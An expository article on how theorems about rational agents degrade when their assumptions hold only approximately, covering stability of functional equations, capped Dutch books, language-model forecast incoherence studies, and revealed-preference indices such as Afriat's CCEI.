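# How Theorems about Rational Agents Hold Up When Their Assumptions Are Only Approximately True

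## What it means for a theorem about agents to hold approximately

An agent theorem derives a conclusion about an agent's beliefs, choices or behaviour from stated assumptions about the agent. The assumptions are usually exact, but real agents meet them only roughly, and how much this changes the conclusion varies greatly between theorems. A forecaster whose probabilities are off by one percentage point can lose only about a cent for each dollar staked, however clever the person betting against her. In other cases, a much smaller error can completely overturn a theorem's prediction. Two players who would carry out a risky joint plan if it were common knowledge may both have to abandon it if each message between them has a one-in-a-million chance of getting lost, an error ten thousand times smaller than the forecaster's.

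Theorems about belief and betting usually assume consistency, meaning that the agent's probabilities all come from one probability distribution, or its choices all come from one utility function (a numerical scale of how good outcomes are). Results in decision theory and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, tend to assume optimality, so the agent takes the best available action every time. Much of game theory assumes common knowledge, where every player knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Results in logic usually assume an agent that finds a proof of anything provable, and many of the other assumptions depend on unlimited computation. No person or trained system meets any of these assumptions. Strictly, a theorem about perfectly consistent agents does not apply to an agent that is inconsistent by one part in a billion. Applying it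 to such an agent requires an approximate version, which allows the assumption to fail by a stated amount and specifies how that affects the conclusion.

In 1940, Stanislaw Ulam posed a general form of this problem when he asked whether a function that nearly respects an algebraic rule must lie near one that respects it exactly. Donald Hyers answered the question for addition a year later. If f(x + y) never differs from f(x) + f(y) by more than ε, then exactly one additive function stays within ε of f everywhere. *A constructive inverse for the Jordan–von Neumann operator on abelian groups* (2026) contains a modern statement of this result. To prove it, setting y = x shows that f(2x)/2 is within ε/2 of f(x). Further doublings change the estimate by at most ε/4, then ε/8, and so on, so the sequence f(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ converges to a limit within ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε of f(x). The limit is additive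 because dividing by 2ⁿ shrinks the original error to zero as n grows.

That is about as well as an approximation can behave. *Existence and uniqueness to several kinds of differential equations* (2014) gives a more general definition, in which an error of ε in the condition leaves the object at most ψ(ε) away from an exact solution, where ψ is an increasing function that starts at zero and is continuous there. Smooth degradation means that the error in the conclusion goes to zero as the error in the assumption does, ideally with a known bound ψ. Abrupt failure means that an arbitrarily small error in the assumption can change the conclusion by a fixed, large amount, so no such ψ exists. For a single problem in fixed units, as the error in the assumption shrinks, the worst-case error in the conclusion must either shrink to zero or level off at some positive amount. Real cases are harder to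 classify because the problem can grow while the error shrinks, and because people measure the error in different ways.

### The size of the error

The word "approximately" covers four separate questions. How large is the error, and in what unit? Does the bound hold in the worst case, or only on average? Does it depend on how long the agent acts or how big its problem is? And is an agent that almost satisfies a condition close to something that satisfies it exactly?

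Whether a theorem holds approximately can depend entirely on how distance is measured. Suppose one forecaster is certain that a train will arrive at exactly noon, and another is certain that it will arrive one second later. The total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability over all outcomes, puts them at the maximum distance of 2, and would still do so if their predictions were only a millisecond apart. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance also takes account of how far apart the outcomes are, so by that measure the forecasts converge as the gap between the predicted times shrinks. *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (Nascimento, 2023) gives an example of this kind, in which the same beliefs stay at the maximum distance from a target by one measure and come arbitrarily close to it by the other. The size of the stakes matters too, because a loss limited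 to one cent per dollar can still reach ten million dollars if the opponent may stake a billion. This is why Nascimento's bound on betting losses fixes the largest stake at one.

An agent's measured error depends on which conditions are checked, as well as on how error is measured. Taylor (2018), in *Discontinuities in the identical satisfaction of equations*, notes that the smallest achievable error in a set of equations can go up when someone adds equations that already follow from the set. Suppose an agent ought to value 101 versions of a car equally, and its valuations of neighbouring versions differ by at most one cent. If only the hundred neighbouring pairs are checked, the agent's error is at most one cent. If the implied condition that versions 1 and 101 have equal value is checked too, the error may be as much as a dollar. So two sets of axioms can be equivalent when they hold exactly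 but not when they hold approximately.

The same average error can also come from many small errors or a few large ones. A doctor whose decisions fall 1% short of the best on average may lose a little with every patient, or may treat 99 patients perfectly and fail the hundredth completely. The same distinction arises in game theory. An epsilon-equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy alone. When ε is zero, it is a Nash equilibrium. Because strategies may be random, a player can satisfy this definition while taking a very bad action, provided it is rare enough. The stricter well-supported equilibrium requires every action that a player ever uses to be within ε of the best.

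*Computing Nash Equilibria* shows that, in two-player games with n actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, an equilibrium with error ε in the strict sense can be computed from one with error ε²/(8n) in the average sense. With a hundred actions each and a target of 0.1, an average error of 0.0000125 is enough. The term "ε-Nash equilibrium" is used for both notions. It means the strict one in *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014) and the average one in Yannakakis's *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008).

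The bound in that formula worsens with n, the number of actions, so it may be useful for ten actions and worthless for a million. A bound can also worsen with time, but it doesn't in a simple case from *The best Ulam constant of the n-th order linear differential operator* (Boutarfass, EL-Fassi and Oukhtite, 2026). The equation y′ + λy = 0 describes a quantity that decays at rate λ. A function that breaks the equation by at most ε at every moment stays within ε/λ of an exact solution for all time, and no smaller multiple of ε is enough to guarantee this. Roughly, decay removes old errors at rate λ while new ones come in at rate ε, so the error stops growing once the two balance.

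Small errors can add up without limit if they don't decay. The exact solutions of y′ = 0 are constants, and the function y = εt satisfies that equation to within ε but drifts arbitrarily far from every constant. An agent's losses can accumulate in the same way. If it loses at most ε per round and weights all rounds equally, its total loss can reach ε times the number of rounds. If it instead gives each round γ times the weight of the round before, with γ below 1, its total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ).

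### "Almost" and "near"

A theorem about how much an agent earns can hold approximately in cases where a theorem about what the agent does fails completely. Suppose an agent must choose between signing a treaty, worth 1, and walking away, worth 1 − ε, where ε is small. If it walks away, it earns only ε less than the optimum, but there is no treaty.

Yannakakis separates the "almost" problem, which is to find something that nearly satisfies a condition, from the "near" problem, which is to find something close to an exact solution. *Strong Approximate Consensus Halving and the Borsuk-Ulam Theorem* (Batziou, Hansen and Høgh, 2021) reports that an ε-equilibrium, which solves the "almost" problem for Nash equilibria, can lie far from every exact equilibrium unless ε is doubly exponentially small in the size of the game. For a game of size n, that is something like 1 divided by 2^(2^n), which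 has about 300 zeros after the decimal point when n = 10.

Batziou and colleagues also have an example with a single agent, which can be pictured as a one-metre strip of cake with 50.5% of its value in the leftmost half-centimetre, 49.5% in the rightmost half-centimetre and nothing in between. The only cut that halves the value exactly falls inside the leftmost half-centimetre. Yet a cut anywhere in the middle divides the value 50.5 to 49.5, so a cut can be 90 centimetres out of place and still be almost fair. Conversely, a cut at the very left end is less than half a centimetre out of place but gives one side everything.

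However, Anderson (1986) proved in *“Almost” implies “near”* that if a property can be expressed in a certain formal language, any object that almost satisfies it is near one that satisfies it exactly. Anderson's examples include fixed points and competitive equilibria.

The argument uses continuity and compactness. Continuity means that a small change in the agent makes only a small change in how badly it violates the condition. Compactness means, roughly, that the possible agents fill a closed and bounded space, so any infinite list of them contains a sublist that converges to some agent in the space. Suppose the claim were false. Then for some distance d, there would be a list of agents with violations of 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on, each at least d away from every agent that satisfies the condition exactly. By compactness, some sublist of these agents converges to a limit agent. By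 continuity, the limit agent's violation is the limit of theirs, which is zero, so it satisfies the condition exactly. But agents on the list come arbitrarily close to it, which contradicts the assumption that they are all at least d away.

This argument shows that for each distance d some ε is small enough, but not how small ε must be. Yannakakis makes the same point about the compactness step in the standard proof that fixed points exist. ε may need to be far smaller than d. For example, if the condition is x¹⁰ = 0, a violation of one ten-billionth still allows x = 0.1.

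The same ε need not work for every problem. *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (2017) notes in a footnote that the ε from Anderson's theorem depends on the particular network, and that for a constant ε the exact and approximate solutions can be far apart. Because ε can depend on the problem, the theorem is also consistent with the case of options A and B. For any fixed gap between the two options, an agent whose shortfall is smaller than the gap has to pick A. The problem arose because the gap shrank along with the error.

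Anderson shows by example how the theorem can sometimes be strengthened to relate the size of the violation to the distance. For systems of linear inequalities, the distance is at most a constant times the violation, a result Nascimento takes from work by Hoffman in 1952 and later authors. The constant depends only on the coefficients of the inequalities.

Even the version without a rate requires several assumptions about the objects involved. Zlatoš (2015), in *Stability of systems of general functional equations in the compact-open topology*, proves such a result for functions that nearly solve a system of equations. If the functions are sufficiently continuous and stay within set bounds, they are close to an exact solution on a compact region, which may be smaller than the region where the equations must nearly hold. If agents follow the same pattern, good behaviour across a wide range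 of tests would support a claim only about a narrower range of situations.

Agent theorems often lack these ingredients, for example when they involve strict inequalities. No fee is both strictly positive and costs the agent nothing. One cent almost qualifies and a tenth of a cent comes closer, but these fees approach zero, which is not positive. Approximate solutions therefore exist to any degree of accuracy, even though there is no exact solution near them. A premise such as "the agent strictly prefers A to B" can fail in the limit in the same way, because a strict preference can weaken step by step toward indifference.

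An infinite horizon causes a different problem. Suppose an agent can cash in an investment at any round n for 1 − 1/n, or never cash it in and get nothing. Cashing in at round 1000 comes within a thousandth of 1, the upper limit on the payoff. But there is no best plan, since waiting one more round always pays more. Worse, as the agent plans to cash in later and later, the payoff approaches 1 while the plan itself approaches waiting forever, which pays nothing.

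When an agent chooses between discrete actions, a small change in her belief can change her action completely. A person who takes an umbrella whenever she thinks the chance of rain is above 30% leaves it at home at 29.9% and takes it at 30.1%. A mistake this close to the threshold adds almost nothing to her expected loss. Whether a theorem still holds approximately may therefore depend on whether its conclusion is about her belief, her expected loss or her action.

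### The order of limits

Suppose a machine presses the wrong button with probability ε in each round, independently of the other rounds. The chance that it gets through T rounds without a mistake is (1 − ε)^T. This chance goes to 1 as ε goes to zero with T fixed, but it goes to 0 as T grows with ε fixed. If ε is one in a million, the machine has about a 37% chance of making no mistakes over a million rounds, and about one chance in 22,000 over ten million.

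"Nearly perfect over a long run" has no definite meaning until someone specifies whether the error rate per round, ε, goes to zero first, the number of rounds, T, goes to infinity first, or both change together. If T equals 1/ε, the chance of a run without errors approaches about 37% as ε shrinks. Anyone who adds a small error to a theorem about an infinite future has let T go to infinity first, often without noticing. The theorem may fail in that limit, but the failure may pose little danger to a system that will run for a thousand rounds.

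### Questions for each case

The same questions apply to every theorem in the sections that follow: which assumption fails, how the failure is measured, and whether that measure is a worst case or an average; what bound on the conclusion follows, and how the bound changes with the horizon and the size of the problem. The last question is whether the approximate conclusions approach the exact theorem as the error shrinks to zero, or whether the exact theorem is badly wrong for any error above zero. The original proof cannot settle this, since it covers only agents whose error is exactly zero.

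## Slightly incoherent probabilities and the loss they allow

Bruno de Finetti's theorem about betting is a good first case because both the error in its assumption and the resulting loss can be measured. An agent names a probability for each of finitely many events and trades bets at those prices. If she gives rain a probability of 0.3, she will buy or sell a ticket worth $1 if it rains for 30 cents. Her probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes yields all of them. De Finetti proved in 1937 that they are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against her, meaning a set of bets at her own prices that together lose her money whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Frank Ramsey had already mentioned this danger in passing.

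In this form the theorem doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. Suppose the agent prices rain at 0.5 and no rain at 0.501. A gambler sells her a ticket on each that pays $1 if it wins. He collects $1.001 and pays out $1, for a sure profit of a tenth of a cent. That profit grows in proportion to the stakes. A gambler can make no sure profit from a coherent agent, but if the stakes have no limit, his sure profit from an incoherent one has no limit either, whether the error is 0.001 or 0.9.

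### Capping the stakes

Now suppose the gambler may stake at most $1 in total, where the stake of a bet is what its ticket pays. Let pᵢ be the agent's probability for event i, and let bᵢ be the gambler's stake on it, positive if he buys the ticket and negative if he sells it. His profit in a given outcome is the sum of bᵢ(zᵢ − pᵢ) over all events, where zᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't. He wants to maximize his profit in the worst outcome while the absolute stakes |bᵢ| add up to at most 1. This is a linear program, which computers solve routinely.

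If a gambler's stakes add up to at most 1, the largest profit he can guarantee is the distance from the agent's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, measured as the largest gap on any single event (the sup-norm). The proof that he can't guarantee more is short. Suppose some coherent probabilities qᵢ all lie within ε of the agent's probabilities pᵢ, and let bᵢ be the gambler's stake on event i. If q were the true distribution, his expected profit would be the sum of bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ), which is at most ε because the stakes add up to at most 1. Some outcome must then pay him ε or less, so he can't guarantee more than ε.

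*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) proves the other half by duality. An opponent picks a probability distribution over outcomes to minimize the gambler's expected profit. She can't push it below his profit in the worst single outcome, because a distribution only averages over outcomes. The expected profit is linear in his bets and in her distribution, and each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set, so by the minimax theorem the result is the same whoever moves first. If she moves first and picks a distribution with event probabilities q, his best reply is to put the whole dollar on the event where q and p differ most, which earns him exactly that gap. She will therefore pick the coherent probabilities whose largest gap from p is smallest.

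An agent within ε of coherence loses at most ε per dollar staked, however many events there are. Few theorems about agents weaken this gradually when their assumptions are only approximately true.

Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a language model's forecasts of a stock's next-day return. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two events can't both happen, and the third happens exactly when one of them does, so the first two probabilities should add up to the third. They add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too little. The gambler buys a bet on each of the first two events and sells a bet on the third, with each bet paying a third of a unit if its event happens. If the return lands between −1 and 1, he receives a third of a unit and owes a third; otherwise he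 receives and owes nothing. Either way he keeps the difference in price, 0.0334/3, or about 0.0111. The nearest coherent probabilities are about 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, each also 0.0111 away from the model's.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) had earlier measured incoherence by a normalised loss in *Two Measures of Incoherence*. They divided the sure loss by an amount held in escrow, either the bookmaker's contribution to the bets or the gambler's. De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, showed that measures based on Dutch books and measures based on distance coincide.

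Other limits on stakes give other distances, which can rank the same agents differently. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen. One bookmaker gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Both lists add up to 1.5, and with a cap on total stakes, each bookmaker's sure loss is at most 1/6 per dollar staked. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) instead divides the gambler's sure profit by the money he puts up. He then earns a rate of 1/3 against the first bookmaker and, by betting only on the first two events, 3/7 against the second.

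Capping each stake separately changes the measure more. Kato (2026) explains in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* that the distance becomes a sum of the gaps on all the events, with weights if the caps differ. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.51 both to an event and to its negation, and repeats the mistake for a thousand unrelated events. A gambler with $1 to stake in total earns one cent, the same as if she had made the mistake once, because this measure depends only on her worst inconsistency. If he may stake $1 on every event and every negation, her inconsistencies add up and he earns $20, compared with two cents for a single mistake.

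### Pooled opinions and random choice

Nascimento proves a more general duality that includes de Finetti's theorem. Take two sets of probability distributions and add to each all the weighted averages of its members. The smallest total variation distance between a member of one set and a member of the other then equals the largest difference in expected payoff that a single payoff function, with values between −1 and 1, can guarantee for every such pair. If nobody can gain more than ε for certain from the agent with stakes of at most one per bet, the agent's prices equal coherent prices plus errors whose absolute values add up to at most ε. Nascimento calls no-arbitrage principles of this kind stable.

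The same result applies to a committee chair who combines the opinions of several advisers. A natural requirement is that if every adviser expects one option to pay at least as much as another, the chair should too. In the relaxed version, the chair may expect the first option to do worse, by up to ε/2 times the range of the difference in payoffs. Nascimento proves that a chair meets this condition exactly when her probabilities lie within ε of some weighted average of the advisers'. Suppose two advisers both rule out the third of three outcomes. One gives the first two outcomes probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the other reverses them. A chair who gives all three outcomes 1/3 is 2/3 away from the nearest weighted average. If she promises to pay $1 if the third outcome happens, both advisers expect the promise to cost nothing. She expects it to cost about 33 cents, the most the relaxed condition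 allows when ε is 2/3.

Nascimento's other application is to people whose choices vary. In the random utility model, a person draws a ranking of all the options from a fixed distribution and takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition that holds for exactly the choice probabilities this model can produce. The condition is that if the person is promised any whole-number rewards for particular choices from particular menus, her expected total does not exceed what some single fixed ranking would earn. If the condition is relaxed so that the total may exceed that amount by up to ε/2 times the spread of the rewards, her choice probabilities still lie within ε of the model, with the gaps summed over every option on every menu.

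Nascimento illustrates this with four numbered options. On menus of two or four, each option is equally likely to be chosen. On menus of three, the lowest-numbered option has a 40% chance and the others have 30% each. No distribution over rankings produces these probabilities. Uniformly random choice is 8/15 away from them, but another mixture of rankings is within 1/10.

This distance ignores how strong the person's preferences are. If two menus both offer tea and coffee, and she always takes tea from one and coffee from the other, she is at least 2 away from the model, even if she barely prefers either drink. A nearly indifferent person can therefore be far from rational by this measure while losing almost nothing.

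### The incoherence of language models

Andrews and Sarkar applied the capped Dutch book to 15 language models. They took 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025, and showed the models each stock's previous 60 daily returns. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. Four ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. Each question went to a fresh session, as if different users had asked them. They collected 365,100 answers, including those from further experiments, mostly from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

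GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, with a mean guaranteed profit of 0.002067 per unit staked. By the duality, some coherent set of probabilities lay within about 0.2 percentage points of all 14 answers on average. The profit reached 0.1% of the stake on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 1% on six. Rounding can't explain profits this large, because the models gave four decimal places, and rounding to that precision can create a profit of at most 0.00005 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a mean of 0.1994, so the nearest coherent probabilities differed from at least one of its answers by about 20 percentage points on average.

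Accuracy varied much less. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157. This may be partly because the guaranteed profit depends on the worst inconsistency among the 14 answers, while the Brier score averages over all of them. Even so, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models had training data from after the forecast dates, which could have improved their accuracy scores.

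Questions with more logical links between them produced more incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks on the same day, adding 16 questions about joint outcomes raised the guaranteed profit by an average of 0.00244, more than the original mean profit for one stock. Extra questions give a gambler more possible bets in any case, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Sets in which the joint events added up to one of the single-stock events yielded 0.00097 more profit than sets in which they didn't. The same comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.0021.

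Irrelevant remarks in the prompt had a larger effect, in some cases raising incoherence by an order of magnitude. The largest increases came from a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and from a statement of optimism. The model also became less coherent when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning or a phone battery at 70%. Some relevant information also raised incoherence, including a news headline about the company. Instructions to start by counting past returns in each range raised it too, although supplying those counts directly lowered it.

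Little of this was random noise, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five repetitions. But when GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in a single query, its incoherence fell almost to zero. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found the same pattern on questions about politics, economics and technology. Across separate conversations, almost every combination of model and probability rule tested produced Dutch books in more than half of the cases. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These rates count all violations equally, regardless of size.

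The models can evidently apply the rules when they see the related questions together. Whether a model counts as nearly coherent therefore depends on whether we treat the agent as one conversation or as the model across all its conversations. A gambler can open as many conversations as he likes, so he can exploit inconsistencies between them.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a reason why better text prediction need not close the gap between the probabilities a model gives the same claim in different conversations. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and the two tend to write in different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 when the question is in the first author's style and (1 − ρ)/2 when it is in the second's, where ρ measures how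 strongly style and author go together. A gambler who sells at the higher price and buys at the lower one makes ρ on the pair of bets, or ρ/2 per unit staked. Style is evidence about who wrote a text, but a user's choice of phrasing is no evidence about the answer to their question.

### What a low score leaves open

Coherence doesn't imply accuracy. As Andrews and Sarkar note, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. When Dragonevskiy trained small language models for coherence alone, against a simulated gambler, the loss from inconsistent answers about a claim and its negation fell by a factor of about 100, but half of the runs ended in uninformative answers. Adding a training term for calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, fixed this. But a model with seven billion parameters was still almost totally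 confident on most questions, even though its incoherence was near zero.

A forecaster's probabilities can also be incoherent without any single answer being miscalibrated. Kato describes a forecaster who always gives an event a probability of 0 or 1 and is always right, but always gives its negation a probability of 1/2. If the event happens half the time, both kinds of answer are calibrated, even though they always add up to 0.5 or 1.5.

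A small change to the answers in this example can cause a large jump in the miscalibration an auditor can prove. Suppose the auditor sees only the answers and averages miscalibration over the two questions. For the original forecaster, the auditor can prove none. Now let the forecaster give the negation 0.499 whenever the event gets 0, and 0.501 whenever it gets 1. The provable miscalibration jumps to just over 1/4, and a smaller shift would have almost the same effect. The auditor now has to compare 0.499 and 0.501 with separate frequencies, and no pattern of outcomes makes all the answers calibrated. Rounding the answers to two decimals removes the jump. The bound on miscalibration is therefore discontinuous, even though the same data give a smooth bound on betting losses. Kato restores continuity by making the bettor's stakes change gradually with the stated probability, but the resulting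 bound can fall far below the exact one.

The score also depends on which events someone asks about. A model that had given only the probabilities 0.4000 and 0.3833 would have been coherent, and the Dutch book appeared only when Andrews and Sarkar also asked about the union. Adding events can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, so a model with a low score on 14 events could have a higher one when a fifteenth is added. The bound also covers only bets placed at one time, and an agent who revises her probabilities can also lose on bets placed at different times.

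Checking everything at once soon becomes impractical. Fifty independent yes-or-no questions have more than 10¹⁵ combinations of answers, and deciding whether an arbitrary list of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Dragonevskiy notes that local coherence is much easier to check. If a gambler may combine bets on at most k claims, for some fixed k, the time needed to find his best book grows only polynomially with the number of claims. (Logical induction limits the gambler's computing time instead.)

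But probabilities that are coherent locally, even on every pair of claims, can be far from coherent overall. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are each in one of two rooms, and an agent is certain that Ann and Ben are in different rooms, that Ben and Cal are, and that Ann and Cal are. Any two of these claims can be true together, so a gambler who can bet on only two of them can't guarantee a profit. But the three can't all be true, so a gambler can profit by selling the agent a bet on each claim, priced at 1/3 and paying 1/3 if the claim is true. The gambler collects 1 and pays out at most 2/3, for a sure profit of at least 1/3.

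### Whether less incoherence is better

The philosopher Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that becoming more coherent is worthwhile even if nobody can be fully coherent. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, illustrates the argument with a man who gives both heads and tails a probability of 0.2. His sure loss is 0.3 per unit staked. As he raises both probabilities to 0.5, the sure loss falls steadily to zero, and his Brier score (here the sum of the two squared errors) falls from 0.68 to 0.5 however the coin lands. So he becomes more accurate and less vulnerable to Dutch books even before he is fully coherent.

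Local repairs can help in the same way. Dragonevskiy extends an earlier result to show that if an agent moves to the nearest probabilities, in Euclidean distance, that satisfy a chosen set of local constraints, her Brier score improves in every possible outcome by at least the square of the distance she moves.

Konek objects that the size of a possible Dutch book is a poor measure of how well probabilities guide action. Suppose the man knows that the coin has a 20% chance of heads. Probabilities of 0.2 for heads and 0.794 for tails leave him open to a small Dutch book, while 0.5 and 0.5 don't. Yet the first pair will on average serve him at least as well as the second in any choice between two options that depend on the coin, and better in some. For example, suppose option A pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, while option B pays −1 on heads and 6 on tails. B is worth 4.6 on average and A only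 3.8. He picks B if his probability of heads is 0.2, but A if it is above 1/3, as it is at 0.5.

Konek's remedy is to measure practical value by how far an agent's choices fall short of the best ones, averaged over the decisions she might face. This average behaves like a scoring rule, a formula such as the Brier score that rewards honest probabilities. Weighting the decisions differently gives a different rule. If the rules for accuracy and practical value are similar enough, some move toward coherence is certain to improve both. Konek proves this for an event and its negation. The Brier score is similar enough to two other common rules, the logarithmic and spherical scores, but those two aren't similar enough to each other. Suppose an agent gives an event probability 0.9 and its negation 0.2. If the logarithmic score measures her accuracy and the spherical score measures her practical value,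 or the reverse, no move toward coherence is guaranteed to improve both.

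## Choices that almost maximise a utility function

Purchases can conflict, much as stated probabilities can. Suppose a shopper buys apples on Monday, when pears are cheaper, and pears on Tuesday, when apples are cheaper. Each day she could have bought the other fruit for less, so her first purchase suggests that she prefers apples and her second that she prefers pears. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference, because it relies only on what people buy and the prices they face.

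A consumer who buys a bundle of goods xₜ at prices pₜ spends pₜ · xₜ, the sum of price times quantity over all goods. Her choice reveals that she prefers xₜ to another bundle xₛ if xₛ would have cost no more at those prices, and strictly prefers it if xₛ would have cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that no cycle of these preferences contains a strict one. The shopper's two purchases violate it.

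Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains them, meaning that each bundle the consumer bought has the highest utility of all those she could afford. It is easy to show that purchases explained by such a function satisfy GARP. Each bundle in a cycle must have at least as much utility as the next. If the next bundle would have cost less, she could have bought it with something extra, so the one she chose must have strictly higher utility. A cycle with such a step would therefore require a bundle to have higher utility than itself.

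For the other direction, *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sets out the inequalities that Afriat used. If the data satisfy GARP, there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases. Roughly, uₜ is the utility of the bundle xₜ, and λₜ is the value of an extra dollar at the time of that purchase. Let U(x) be the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ) over all t. The inequalities ensure that U(xₜ) = uₜ, and any bundle that costs no more than xₜ at prices pₜ has utility at most uₜ, so U explains every purchase.

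GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and most people fail it if they make enough choices. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) examines an experiment in which 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three assets. Only 20 satisfied GARP.

### How large is a violation?

*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives a small example with three goods and three purchases. The table shows what each bundle costs at each set of prices.

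| Prices | Bundle 1: (1,1,2) | Bundle 2: (1,2,1) | Bundle 3: (1,1,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1,4) | 11 (bought) | 8 | 15 |
| (2,3,1) | 7 | 9 (bought) | 8 |
| (2,4,3) | 12 | 13 | 15 (bought) |

The consumer bought bundle 1 when bundle 2 was cheaper, and bundle 2 when bundle 1 was cheaper, so these two choices form a cycle. Bundles 2 and 3 form a cycle in the same way. All three bundles also form a cycle, since she chose 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1.

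To compute Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), we keep a comparison only if the rejected bundle would have cost at most a fraction e of what the consumer spent. The CCEI is the supremum of the values of e for which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP. Bundle 1 would have cost 7/9 of what she paid for bundle 2, and bundle 2 would have cost 8/11 of what she paid for bundle 1. A cycle disappears once any of its comparisons is dropped, so the cycle between bundles 1 and 2 disappears when e falls below 7/9. The other two cycles disappear when e falls below 8/9. The CCEI is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78.

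Hal Varian's index allows a different fraction for each purchase and measures the smallest overall cut needed, for example the smallest average cut. Here it is enough to cut only the second budget, by just over 2/9, which makes the average cut about 7.4%. Houtman and Maks's index is the largest share of purchases that together satisfy GARP. Dropping the second purchase leaves a consistent pair, so the index is 2/3.

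The money pump index of Echenique, Lee and Shum measures how much a trader could make from the consumer's inconsistent choices. She paid 3 more for bundle 1 than bundle 2 would have cost, and later paid 2 more for bundle 2 than bundle 1 would have cost. A trader who exploited both choices would make 5 on total spending of 20, or 25%. The cycle between bundles 2 and 3 yields 3 out of 24, or 12.5%, and the cycle of three yields 7 out of 35, or 20%. The mean is about 19%. These figures count each cycle once and don't show whether a trader could repeat it.

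The CCEI is the most popular of these indices partly because it is easy to compute. A computer can try a value of e, check GARP, and keep halving the range that contains the answer. Varian's index and that of Houtman and Maks are harder to compute in general, but Kader notes that integer-programming solvers usually find them quickly. Computing the mean and median money pump is NP-hard. Just 25 purchases allow more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten. Kader estimates the mean and median by sampling sets of cycles from which all the others can be built. For 396 households whose supermarket purchases violated GARP, this took seconds and gave nearly the same answers as an earlier approximation that used only cycles of up to four purchases.

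### An approximate version of Afriat's theorem

Polisson and Quah (2024) prove an approximate version of Afriat's theorem for the CCEI in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. Purchases satisfy GARP at a fraction e if and only if some well-behaved utility function rates each bundle bought at least as highly as every bundle that would have cost at most e times as much. If the axiom holds with a 5% allowance, the conclusion holds with the same allowance, however many goods or purchases there are. Measured this way, Afriat's theorem degrades as smoothly as de Finetti's theorem does when the gambler's total stakes are capped.

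But the bound concerns what the consumer could have saved, and her actual purchases can be far from those of any utility maximiser. Suppose she has a dollar a day to spend on red and green ink. On Monday red costs $1 a litre and green costs 99 cents, and she buys only red. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she buys only green. Her CCEI is 0.99. But to satisfy GARP at these prices while still spending the full dollar each day, she would have to move almost half of one day's money to the other colour. If the price gap shrinks to a hundredth of a cent, her CCEI rises to 0.9999, but the required change is still almost half a dollar.

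A small change in the prices would also remove the violation, since her choices would be consistent if the prices were equal. So whether she is close to a utility maximiser depends on whether she errs in what she buys or in how she perceives prices. If she doesn't notice differences of a cent, she may be almost perfectly rational but still hard to predict.

### The dispute over the CCEI

Many empirical papers say that a consumer with a CCEI of 0.8 wastes 20% of her income. Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies some goal she could have reached more cheaply, but no utility function fits her choices. If her goal is just to own the same bundles, the waste need not be 20%. In one example with a CCEI of 0.8, a consumer spends 1 on each of two bundles. Buying both at the second set of prices would have saved 0.2 of the 2 she spent,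 or 10%. Buying each bundle at the prices she paid for the other would have saved 35%.

Echenique also argues that the CCEI can rank people wrongly. Alice and Bob each divide a budget between two goods in ten periods, with prices alternating between (1/3, 1) and (1/2, 1/2). Alice spends 10% on the first good and 90% on the second, except in the tenth period, when she does the reverse. Bob alternates between these two splits every period. Alice seems much closer to having one stable set of preferences, but both have a CCEI of 0.8.

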